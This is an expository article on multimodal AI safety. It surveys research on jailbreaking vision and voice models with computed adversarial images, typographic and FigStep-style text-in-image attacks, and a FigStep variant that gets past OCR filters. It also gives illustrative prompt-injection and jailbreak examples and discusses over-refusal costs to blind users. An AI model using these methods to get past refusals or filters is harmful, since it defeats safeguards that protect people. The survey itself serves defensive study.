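# Safety of multimodal AI systems as images, speech and video are added

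## How a language model takes in and produces pictures and sound

Multimodal AI systems work with more than one kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio and video. Researchers call each kind a modality. ChatGPT started in 2022 as a text-only service. Between 2023 and 2026, its developer OpenAI, Google and other companies extended their language models to photographs, speech, image generation and video. Some of the resulting safety problems involve inputs. Developers had trained text models to refuse harmful requests and added filters, but a request could now arrive as a picture or a sound. Other problems involve outputs, because people can use a convincing generated voice or photograph to deceive others.

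### From a photograph to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. The software converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before the model processes it. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the announcement of a model for text, images and sound, reports that one short greeting takes 24 tokens in English and 33 in Gujarati, where the previous tokenizer needed 145. To write, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Engineers call this autoregressive generation.

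Pictures and sounds contain no words to cut up, so they need another way in. Suppose someone photographs a bicycle and asks aloud, "What's wrong with the back wheel?" Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, set out the usual path in three steps. In the first, each input X_i passes through an encoder of its own, E_i, a network that turns raw data into vectors:

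Z_i = E_i(X_i)

The photograph is X_1. In LLaVA, an open vision-language model from 2023, a photograph first goes through an encoder taken from CLIP, a system that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The encoder divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches and produces a vector for each patch. A small component called the projection then converts these vectors to the size the language model requires, and the results are image tokens. The spoken question is X_2. The sample code in *Voice agents*, OpenAI's guide for developers, uses 24,000 measurements a second, a rate at which three seconds of speech become a list of 72,000 numbers. An audio encoder condenses them into a much shorter series of vectors.

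The second step, fusion, joins the two:

Z_joint = f(Z_1, ..., Z_n)

The simplest f lays the sequences end to end. LLaVA, which takes typed questions, puts the image tokens in front of the text tokens and runs them all through the language model in the same way. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) keeps the picture outside the text sequence and uses cross-attention, a calculation of how much weight each piece of text should give to each part of the picture. Under either design the question about the back wheel can draw on the patches that show it. The last step produces the answer, one token at a time:

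Y = g(Z_joint)

Here Y might be "The rear tyre is flat."

The notation separates fusion from answering, but in LLaVA the same language model layers mix image tokens with words and work out the answer. This matters for safety because Z_1 consists of vectors. The photograph need never be turned into a sentence, so a word filter on the user's message can't check what the picture shows. It also matters that LLaVA's developers built it from parts that had been trained separately. They left the encoder unchanged, trained only the projection on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained the projection and the language model together. Any earlier training in refusing requests that the language model in such a system had received used only text.

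Models usually take in video as a series of still images. Flamingo sampled one frame per second and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL (2024) sampled two, so anything that happened between those frames was lost.

### Two ways to build a voice assistant

ChatGPT's first voice feature was a chain of three models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) explains that a speech recogniser called Whisper turned the user's words into text, and a text-to-speech model read the reply aloud. The language model between them handled only text. The average delay was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 as the language model and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 received no information about tone of voice or background noise, and could not tell that several people were talking. For GPT-4o, the company trained a single network end to end across text, vision and audio, and the average delay fell to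 about a third of a second.

A chained design is easy to inspect because the user's speech is turned into text before the language model acts on it, and the assistant's reply is written as text before anyone hears it. OpenAI still recommends this design to developers who want that control. They can store the transcript, run policy checks before the model responds, and generate speech only from an approved answer. A filter on the transcript misses anything the speech recogniser dropped, but the language model doesn't receive it either.

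In an end-to-end model, sound goes straight into the network, so a text filter can work only on a transcript made by a separate program. For GPT-4o, an end-to-end model, OpenAI ran its existing text moderation classifier over transcripts, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*. A sneer, a sob or a second voice in the room can then influence the model's answer without appearing in the transcript.

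In the newest design, presented in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), a voice model listens and speaks at the same time (full duplex) and passes harder questions to a second model in the background. Because the user and the model don't take turns, the system has to infer where one message stops and the next begins. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes a server that uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who is speaking. The server keeps the newest message provisional because its wording and even its assigned speaker may still change. Parts of OpenAI's safety system depend on these reconstructed messages. Finalizing a message early fragments the record, but waiting delays every check that needs the final text.

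### Two ways to make a picture

Most image generators of the early 2020s, including Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's later DALL·E models, use diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, across the whole image at once, until a picture is left. In the notation of *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024), the network receives the noisy picture z_t and the encoded prompt e_x at each step t, and estimates the noise in the picture, ε_θ(z_t, e_x, t). The program removes some of that noise and repeats the step, using the prompt each time to guide the result.

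Autoregressive models generate images much as language models generate text. A tokenizer converts images into sequences of codes from a fixed vocabulary, a network predicts the codes one after another, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. Emu3, one of the models that Liu and colleagues survey, puts text, images and video into one shared vocabulary and generates all of them by predicting the next token. Some models are hybrids. Next-GPT, for example, uses a language model to interpret the request and a separate diffusion model to produce the image.

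Whether a chat model generates images itself or uses a separate generator affects what a filter can check, much as it does with voice. When the model sends a written prompt to a separate generator, a filter can inspect that prompt. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation embedded deep in the architecture of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) calls autoregressive. GPT-4o can also transform pictures that a user uploads. A request may then consist of an uploaded photograph, ten minutes of conversation and the words "now make it winter", so a filter can learn very little from the last message alone.

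### When each channel opened

Companies often announced features before releasing them. OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024 as a model that takes in and produces text, sound and images, but that day the public got only text and image input with text output. Google's model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash listed image output as experimental. Gemini Omni Flash, which accepts text, images, audio and video, brought video output to a general-purpose model, though stand-alone video generators such as OpenAI's Sora already existed. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) reported its launch at Google's developer conference. Google said in *Introducing Gemini Omni* that it was holding back speech editing in existing videos while it tested how to offer this responsibly.

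| Ability | Date | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Image input | September 2023 | ChatGPT, for paying users (OpenAI) |
| Speech, chained | September 2023 | ChatGPT, in the same release |
| Speech, end to end | Announced May 2024, in ChatGPT for subscribers from September 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) |
| Live video input | December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, for developers |
| Image output from the chat model itself | March 2025 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) |
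| Video output | May 2026 | Gemini Omni Flash (Google) |
| Speech, full duplex | July 2026 | GPT-Live in ChatGPT (OpenAI) |

A new model sometimes lacks a type of input or output that the old one supported. GPT-Live launched without live video, so ChatGPT users who wanted to show the assistant something through the camera had to go back to an older voice mode. By late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed successors, including GPT-Live-1.1 and the image model ChatGPT Images 2.6.

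### Refusals and filters

Developers rely on two main safeguards. The first, refusal training, changes the language model itself. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and then on human judgements of which answers are better. In the notation above, this adjusts g so that a refusal becomes the likely Y whenever Z_joint represents a harmful request. The training only makes refusals more likely, and it does not guarantee that the model will refuse a harmful request in an unfamiliar form.

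A safety classifier is a separate model that checks what goes in or what comes out and can block it. OpenAI described several for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. Text classifiers look at the request before generation begins, image classifiers look at the pictures a user uploads, and a last check examines the finished image before the user gets it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the next version kept the same foundations and added to them. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards.)

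Speech makes the last check harder because the listener has already heard the first half of a sentence before the system can check the whole, whereas a finished picture can be held back until a classifier has approved it. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run during the conversation. When they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, or end the call in higher-risk cases. When GPT-Live passes work to another model, that model's safety training also shapes the result, so refusals learned by both models can affect the same conversation.

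The model's refusals and the classifiers around it can fail separately, which is a reason to test them separately. For GPT-Live, OpenAI had red teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, test the trained model with the surrounding safeguards switched off. These tests measure only the refusals, while a user of the finished product would also face the classifiers.

### Jailbreaks, injections and perturbations

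In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. For example, a bookshop's AI assistant might be trained never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A customer who types a question about who committed the crime and is refused could then write the same question on paper, upload a photograph of it, and get the answer.

In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that the model processes, and the user is the victim. For example, a traveller photographs a café menu and asks for a translation. The café's owner has added an instruction in small print that AI assistants should praise the soup. The model follows this instruction as if it came from the traveller, and tells the traveller that the soup is excellent.

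An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an image or a sound. To a person, a photograph of a cat looks the same before and after; the model calls the altered copy a toaster. If F stands for the whole path from input to output, the attacker looks for a change δ that minimises

L(F(X + δ), Y_target), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L measures how far the output is from the one the attacker wants, and ε caps the size of the change so that people will not notice it. This term names a technique, while the other two say who is attacking whom. A perturbation can therefore serve a jailbreak or an injection, and many of both need no perturbation at all. The bookshop customer needed only a pen.

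How much an attacker can compute depends on their access to the model. Someone with the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the output and use this to search for a working δ. Researchers call this white-box access, and anyone who downloads an open model such as LLaVA has it. They can also retrain the model to weaken its refusals, and they don't have to run a safety classifier. A ChatGPT user has black-box access, which means they can only send queries and see the replies. An attacker with this access has to use trial and error, or build the attack on an open model and hope that it transfers to the closed one.

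Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, and the rest are in between or mixed. Fifty-eight involve images or video, and only nine involve audio. The survey leaves out preprints, so its coverage of the newer channels is probably behind.

Grey-box access lies between the two extremes, with the attacker having some components but not others. Liu and colleagues put attacks on the encoder in this category. Many open vision-language models reuse a published CLIP-type encoder, so an attacker without a model's full weights may still have an exact copy of the part that processes its pictures. Jain and colleagues point out that encoders inherit the weaknesses of the models they came from, and that small pixel changes first devised against ordinary image classifiers can also mislead encoders.

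## 2021 to 2023: images as input

The first safety problem with image input appeared in OpenAI's CLIP, more than two years before ChatGPT could take in a photograph. CLIP, whose encoder LLaVA later reused, scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, so it can classify a photograph by picking the best match from a list of labels. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP's neurons, the small units of calculation in the network, and found that many respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes one that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

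Alec Radford, who had developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read and suggested attacking it with writing. The attacks worked very well. CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note that said "iPod", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. Dollar signs over a picture of a poodle activated a neuron for finance, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* shows a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" printed over it eight times, for which CLIP scored "iPod" at 95.5% and "meerkat" at 0.2%. The researchers called this a typographic attack, and OpenAI said it needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

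These attacks only made CLIP mislabel images, since it had no refusal behavior to bypass. But if the same neurons respond to a thing and to its written name, any vision-language model built on CLIP's encoder can confuse the two.

### Computed images that undo refusals

In June 2023 two research groups showed that a computed image could make open vision-language models produce what their safety training discouraged. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) attacked three models to which they had white-box access. Two of them, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, use the language model Vicuna. The third was a version of LLaVA built on Meta's Llama 2, which had the most thorough safety training of any open model the researchers knew of.

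"Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models" (2023) describes a picture adjusted to make MiniGPT-4 as likely as possible to write 66 insulting sentences about a gender, a race and humanity. The researchers paired this picture with 40 harmful instructions, many on other subjects, and judged ten answers to each by hand. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The last column gives the rate for a string of text that they computed for the same purpose.

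| Kind of request | Ordinary picture | Changed by up to 16 of 255 steps | Changed without limit | Computed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a group | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

MiniGPT-4's refusals were weak even without an attack. When shown an ordinary picture, it complied with about half the requests for disinformation and violence. The LLaVA version was harder to attack. Qi and colleagues gave it 1,225 text openings that tend to provoke abusive continuations, and it wrote something toxic for 9.2% of them without an attack and 52.3% with one.

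Unexpectedly, an image computed from insults also made the model more likely to give instructions for a murder. Qi and colleagues compare their method to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task by optimising its input and leaving its weights unchanged. On this account, the image acts like brief retraining, and the model generalises from it as it would from other training examples.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried the narrower task of altering images to make a model write a particular toxic phrase. The altered images worked every time on three open systems, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. LLaVA required only a fifth to a third as much change to the image as the others, although all three systems work similarly. The researchers checked only whether the phrase appeared in the answer. When an attacked model gave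 advice on committing a crime, the advice was poor, which they attributed to the model's limited ability.

### Why pixels give an attacker more room than words

Take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the picture consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose that an attacker may move each value by at most 8 steps, which is hard to see. Every value then has 17 possible settings: 8 lower, 8 higher and the original. (Values close to 0 or 255 have slightly fewer.) The number of different pictures is about

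17^150,528 ≈ 10^185,000

Now suppose that the attacker types 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible strings is

100,000^20 = 10^100

Nobody could try out either set, and a model would treat most of those pictures alike. The bigger difference lies in how an attacker can search. With the model's weights, the attacker can calculate a gradient, a list of numbers g_i that give the effect of a small step in each of the 150,528 values. Let S be the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. For small changes δ_i,

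change in S ≈ g_1·δ_1 + g_2·δ_2 + ... + g_150,528·δ_150,528

Suppose every g_i has a size of 0.00001, some positive and some negative. If the attacker moves every value 8 steps in whichever direction raises S, the small effects add up, and S rises by 150,528 × 8 × 0.00001, or about 12. This makes the answer the attacker wants more than 160,000 times as likely. Random noise of the same strength would typically change S by only about 0.03, because its effects mostly cancel out. The formula holds only for small changes, so real attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

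An attacker can't improve text gradually in this way, because there is no token a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". The attacker has to swap whole tokens and check what happens. In the comparison by Qi and colleagues, searching for text took about 12 times as much computation as searching for a picture, and the resulting text was weaker in every category than the picture that could be altered without limit. They cautioned that better ways to search for text might narrow the gap.

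Carlini and colleagues had evidence that the search was the problem. Two existing text attacks had made Vicuna write toxic phrases in at most 8% of cases, which could have meant that Vicuna was robust. The researchers therefore tested the attacks on GPT-2, an older model, using cases for which they had already found a working string by brute force. The better attack solved 11% of them. An attack that misses so many known solutions can't show that a model is safe, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that stronger text attacks would succeed. Zou and colleagues published one soon afterwards.

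Defenders can try to clean a picture before it reaches the model. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to restore it. MiniGPT-4 had produced toxic continuations 66.0% of the time when given adversarial images altered without limit. Cleaning those images cut the rate to between 31.0% and 33.8%, slightly below the 34.8% for an ordinary picture. Images with the subtlest alterations were harder to clean. They had raised the rate to 53.6%, and cleaning reduced it to between 37.5% and 49.8%, depending on the amount of noise.

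### Harmful words shown as a picture

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) put the harmful part of a request into an image as plain printed text and kept the typed message harmless. This attack needs no gradients or access to the model's weights. They tried 500 harmful questions on six open models, five times each, and judged the answers by hand. They counted a question as a success if any of the five tries produced a prohibited answer. The average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% for typed questions.

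The average combines very different results. One version of MiniGPT-4 already answered 83.4% of the typed questions, so the picture could add little. CogVLM's rate rose from 8.2% to 87.0%, mostly because it had failed to understand questions without an image. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% for typed questions and 81.6% for FigStep. The most telling result is the rise from 23.8% to 82.6% for the MiniGPT-4 version built on Llama 2, which was the best of the MiniGPT-4 versions at refusing.

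Gong and colleagues tested whether the picture or the wording mattered by typing out everything that FigStep divides between the image and the message. On a smaller set of 50 questions, this text-only version succeeded 60% of the time with LLaVA and 30% with MiniGPT-4, while FigStep reached 92% and 90%. Moving the words into a picture therefore had an effect of its own, but it was not sufficient. A picture of the bare question, with a request to answer it, succeeded no more than 26% of the time on any of the three models they tried.

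Inside LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the vectors for typed harmful questions formed a group clearly separate from those for typed harmless ones. When FigStep put the questions into images, the two groups overlapped. The models could read the words in the images well enough to answer, but the distinction their refusals depended on had largely disappeared.

FigStep also worked better than the computed images. Gong and colleagues picked 150 questions that the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 had always refused in typed form. FigStep got answers to 82% of those about illegal activity, 38% about hate speech and 86% about malware. The method of Qi and colleagues got answers to 30%, 6% and 10%. Their method was at a disadvantage because it used one image for every question, but an attacker who could use FigStep would still have had little reason to compute an image.

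### What OpenAI tested before release

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes the tests for GPT-4V, the model behind ChatGPT's first image input. To see whether jailbreaks worked better as images, OpenAI turned a large collection of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. It also replaced words in harmful requests with pictures, such as a knife for "kill", and trained the model on examples of this kind. After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's internal evaluations.

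OpenAI added a separate filter that uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the words in an uploaded picture and a moderation system to score them. With this filter and the extra training, GPT-4V refused every request in a test set of screenshots, but attacks by outside researchers sometimes succeeded. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 36% for FigStep against GPT-4V, and 70% for a variant that Gong and colleagues designed to get past the OCR check. The variant splits the text into pieces that look harmless separately.

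#### Who is this, and where was it taken?

Image input also raised a privacy problem, because a user can photograph a stranger and ask for a name. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V could identify photos of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees. It then trained the model to refuse such requests. The model refused more than 98% of them, and its accuracy at naming people fell to 0%. It also learned to refuse questions about a person's race or age, and requests for "ungrounded inferences", which are conclusions about people that the picture can't support, such as an answer to "who is more dangerous?" It refused all the test requests for such inferences. When a tester had asked an early version for advice for a woman in a picture, the model focused on her body weight.

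These refusals disadvantaged blind people. By September 2023, Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people with impaired vision, had 16,000 blind and low-vision testers using GPT-4V, and together they asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what the people around them looked like, which sighted people can see for themselves. As a compromise, OpenAI decided that the tool would describe faces without naming anyone, but it left open whether models should identify public figures and whether blind users should get special treatment.

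The card did not list requests to locate a photograph among those GPT-4V refuses. OpenAI judged that the model could usually narrow a photograph down to a city at best, which made it less useful for tracking someone down, but the company published no accuracy figure. The technology could sometimes be more precise than that. In 2021, OpenAI staff had run their own photographs through CLIP and found that it could often recognise San Francisco and sometimes the neighbourhood.

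#### Mistakes about what a picture shows

Some risks arose without an attacker. Medically trained testers found that GPT-4V could answer the same question about a scan correctly one time and wrongly the next. It also mixed up left and right. Doctors read a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image is the patient's left, and confusing the two can put a diagnosis on the wrong side of the body. OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical function.

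GPT-4V misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from diagrams of their chemical structure, although it sometimes recognised poisonous mushrooms. When testers showed it the flags of two states and asked where to move, it favoured whichever flag came first. A tester for Be My Eyes reported that the model "very confidently" described an item that was not on the menu. Be My Eyes told its users not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street.

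### Computed images often failed to transfer

OpenAI did not release GPT-4V's weights, so outsiders who wanted to attack it with a computed image mainly had to compute the image on an open model and hope it transferred. Earlier results gave some reason to expect that it would. The text strings that Zou and colleagues had found with open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Qi and colleagues had seen some transfer with images too. Pictures computed on the two Vicuna-based models raised the rate of toxic continuations in LLaVA from 9.2% to 17.9% in one case and 20.6% in the other.

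Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models, 18 of which they had built for the purpose. An image computed against one model always jailbroke that model, whether or not its language model had gone through safety training. The image did not jailbreak other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. An image computed against eight models at once jailbroke all eight and took about as long to compute as an image for one model, but it failed on every model outside the group.

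The researchers then tested easier cases, using models that started from identical parts and differed only in having some extra training data. An image computed on one model raised the score for harmful and useful answers on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. The effect gradually faded with further training of the same model on the same data. The attack did not transfer to a target trained in two stages instead of one. Only an attack on eight near-copies of a target came close to full success, and even that failed on the two-stage model.

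These results fit with those of Qi and colleagues better than they first appear to, because Qi and colleagues counted toxic language, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues required answers that would actually help someone do harm, a higher bar. The results also show that products built on a slightly retrained open model are most exposed, since an attacker may well have eight near-copies of such a model but seldom has them for a closed commercial one. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that their serious efforts to make transferable image jailbreaks had mostly failed, but they did not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible.

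### Computed images against current models

Researchers have since become good at transferring images for a different purpose, making a model misidentify what a picture shows. They take two pictures, say a pizza and some elephants, and change the pizza picture slightly so that a model describes it as elephants. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all made this mistake when given the altered pizza picture through their ordinary chat websites.

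Adversarial attacks often succeed against recent closed models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the newer Claude 4.7. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used 1,000 pairs of images against three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its method succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, 21.5 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

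Attack success rates depend on how closely the model's description has to match the target picture. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), four older methods scored 0% on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, two Claude 4.6 models and two Gemini models when the required similarity was 0.9 out of 1. One test in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* required only 0.3.

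These figures measure mistakes, such as reporting elephants in a picture of a pizza, not agreement to help with something harmful. One plausible reason these mistakes transfer while jailbreaks mostly didn't is that every company's model has to learn what elephants look like, so the models probably represent elephants in similar ways. An image jailbreak depends on how one particular language model reacts to a very odd input. A shared encoder did not help jailbreaks to transfer, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The mistakes can still do damage when someone relies on the description, as a blind user does, or when an AI agent acts on it.

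### Readable pictures against current models

FigStep still worked on some models two years after its publication. Kumar and colleagues, who work for the safety-testing company Enkrypt AI, tried it on Meta's Llama 4 models, which had rarely answered the same requests as text. FigStep's success rate reached 75% for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but only 9.1% for a general set of harmful requests. The variant that splits up the text reached 89% and 40.8%, respectively. On the questions about dangerous materials, the highest success rates against GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4.5V were 17% to 24%. The researchers couldn't tell whether these two models were more robust or just more cautious in general. A language model, GPT-4.1, judged all the answers.

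A broader comparison finds that adding an image does not generally make attacks more successful. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) used 363 harmful scenarios that experienced red teamers had written in two versions, one with text alone and one with text and an image. They tested both versions on four models between October 2025 and January 2026. An earlier study had run the same scenarios on those models' predecessors. The table shows the attack success rates in English.

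| Earlier model → later model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.3% → 11.6% | 7.0% → 10.9% |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30.1% → 17.7% | 8.4% → 18.6% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63.6% → 55.4% | 61.2% → 45.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31.9% → 30.5% | 45.4% → 31.9% |

Ford and colleagues conclude that attack success rates have fallen in three of the four families. For GPT, that conclusion depends partly on their comparing the earlier English results with an average of English and Spanish for the newer models, since GPT-5 did much better in Spanish. In English alone, its overall rate was about 18%, against 19% for GPT-4o. The overall rate changed little because GPT-5 resisted text attacks much better than GPT-4o but image attacks much worse. Claude shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

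Two features of the test limit what it can show about pictures. An attack counted as successful if an annotator rated the answer above the lowest of five grades of harm, so even mildly harmful answers counted. In 211 of the 363 scenarios with images, the harmful words were in the typed text, next to a harmless picture. Only 89 put the words in the image, as FigStep does. Particular models could therefore have a real weakness to words in images, such as the one Kumar and colleagues found in Llama 4, even though the averages for text and images are nearly equal.

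An attack can also fail because a visual puzzle is too hard for the model to understand. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) tests three families of attack, one of which disguises the request as a riddle. With a text riddle, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 37.9% of the time and fully complied 22.2% of the time. With a visual riddle, it refused less often (25.8%) but also complied less often (5.4%), because it misunderstood the request 67.8% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B also refused less often and misunderstood more often when the riddle was visual. A later model that solves such riddles more reliably would lose this accidental protection unless its refusals also improved.

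## 2024: models that listen and speak

GPT-4o's end-to-end voice mode picks up a speaker's accent and can in principle answer in any voice. Between March and June 2024, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for the resulting risks on OpenAI's behalf. The company then based measurements and safeguards on their findings. It concluded that voice did not meaningfully raise the most serious risks it tracked at the time, which were cyberattacks, biological and other mass-casualty weapons, persuasion and autonomous action by the model. The smaller problems were more interesting, and they stayed relevant because ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era until July 2026, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out.

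### Answering in the user's voice

In one test recording that OpenAI published, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice that resembles the tester's, though nobody had asked it to imitate them. OpenAI saw this only rarely but still listed it as a weakness of the model at release.

A likely cause is autoregressive generation, because the sequence the model continues in a voice conversation contains the user's speech as well as its own. If the model fails to track whose turn it is, the most natural continuation is more of the user's speech, in the user's voice. A chained assistant can't make this error because its text-to-speech program never receives the user's recording.

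A fraudster could exploit the same ability by uploading a clip of someone and asking GPT-4o to speak as that person. OpenAI used two safeguards against both the accident and the misuse. The first was training the model to answer in a preset voice. The company worked with voice actors to create a few of these voices and placed a sample of one in the system message, the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. In all the audio examples used for this stage of training, the ideal answer was in the sampled voice.

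The second safeguard is a separate classifier that compares the model's voice with the chosen preset while the model is speaking, and blocks the output if they don't match. OpenAI tested it on other preset voices, on clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and on recordings of various people. It reported two scores:

precision = true alarms / all alarms = 0.96

recall = true alarms / all real deviations = 1.0

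These figures are for English. In other languages, precision was 0.95 and recall was again 1.0. The classifier therefore caught every meaningful deviation in the test, and about one alarm in 25 was false.

The recall figure is reassuring, but the precision figure is harder to apply to real use because it depends on how common deviations are. Suppose a test contains 1,000 conversations with a wrong voice and 1,000 without. The classifier catches all of the first group and raises about 42 false alarms in the second, for a precision of 0.96. If only one conversation in 1,000 went wrong in daily use, a million conversations would produce 1,000 true alarms and more than 41,000 false ones, and precision would be about 2%. The real numbers may be much better than in this hypothetical case, but OpenAI acknowledged that the system's false alarms led it to cut off more conversations than necessary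 when people spoke languages other than English.

According to OpenAI, testers found two years later that GPT-Live, the successor to this voice mode, followed the rules on voice cloning and impersonation before it had any special safety training. ChatGPT still offers only preset voices, and there are now nine. Since July 31, 2026, supported GPT-Live audio has also carried SynthID, an inaudible watermark that OpenAI's public checking tool can detect.

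### What a voice gives away

A voice can identify its owner, much as a face can. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse when someone asks who is speaking in a recording, unless the words give the answer. The model may attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln when a stranger recites it, but it should decline to name a celebrity who reads out a random sentence.

An early version of the model refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. Accuracy on permitted questions rose from 70% to 83%, and the remaining errors were typically refusals to attribute a famous quotation. OpenAI accepted these errors for the sake of privacy, as it had with faces in GPT-4V.

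People can also ask GPT-4o what a speaker is like. OpenAI divided such questions into two groups. The model should refuse to guess traits that can't be determined from sound alone, and OpenAI's list of these includes race, occupation, religion, intelligence, sexual preference and criminal history. It should answer cautiously about traits that can plausibly be judged by ear, such as accent and nationality, for example by saying that someone sounds British. The share of correct responses rose from 60% in the early version to 84% in the released one.

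At 84%, this was the weakest of the voice safeguards that OpenAI scored. GPT-4V had refused every test request for an unfounded inference from a photograph, although that was a different test. The 84% also combines the two kinds of question, so we can't tell from it how many errors were guesses about someone's intelligence and how many were over-cautious answers about an accent. Guesses about intelligence are much worse, particularly if an employer or a landlord is asking.

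GPT-4o could also have treated people differently because of how they sound, even when no one asked it to judge them. OpenAI tested for this by comparing how the model responded to three of the company's preset voices and to 27 English voices of men and women from many countries. Its scores on four tests of knowledge and common sense were slightly lower for the varied voices, but the difference was not significant, and its refusals did not vary with the voice. A speech generator produced all the test questions from samples of these voices, so they contained little of the hesitation and mumbling of ordinary speech.

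### Refusals in clean speech and in noise

OpenAI's main finding on harmful requests to GPT-4o was that refusals learned in text also worked in speech. It used a speech generator to read requests from its existing safety tests aloud, then graded a transcript of each spoken answer. In the main text of the GPT-4o system card, answers were safe 95% of the time for typed requests and 93% for spoken ones. The model avoided refusing harmless requests 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech.

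OpenAI also published a second set of figures for an evaluation it describes in the same way. In both an appendix to the card and the web version, the model gave safe answers 99% of the time for text and 100% for audio, and avoided needless refusals 89% of the time for text and 91% for audio. The two sets differ on how safe the model was, but both show that speech made little difference, which was what OpenAI wanted to find out.

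OpenAI was stricter about erotic and violent material in speech than in text because it judged that such material can be more evocative when a voice performs it. It blocked the output whenever the transcript of a user's request contained erotic or violent language. Because a model that generates sound may sing, OpenAI also built new filters to detect and block music for copyright reasons. For the first limited release, it instructed the model not to sing at all.

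Despite the good result on refusals, OpenAI reported "anecdotal evidence" that the model's safety weakened when the input audio was poor or contained background noise or echoes. Interruptions, intentional or not, had a similar effect. The company gave no figures for these effects and said its remedies for such problems were still at an early stage or in development.

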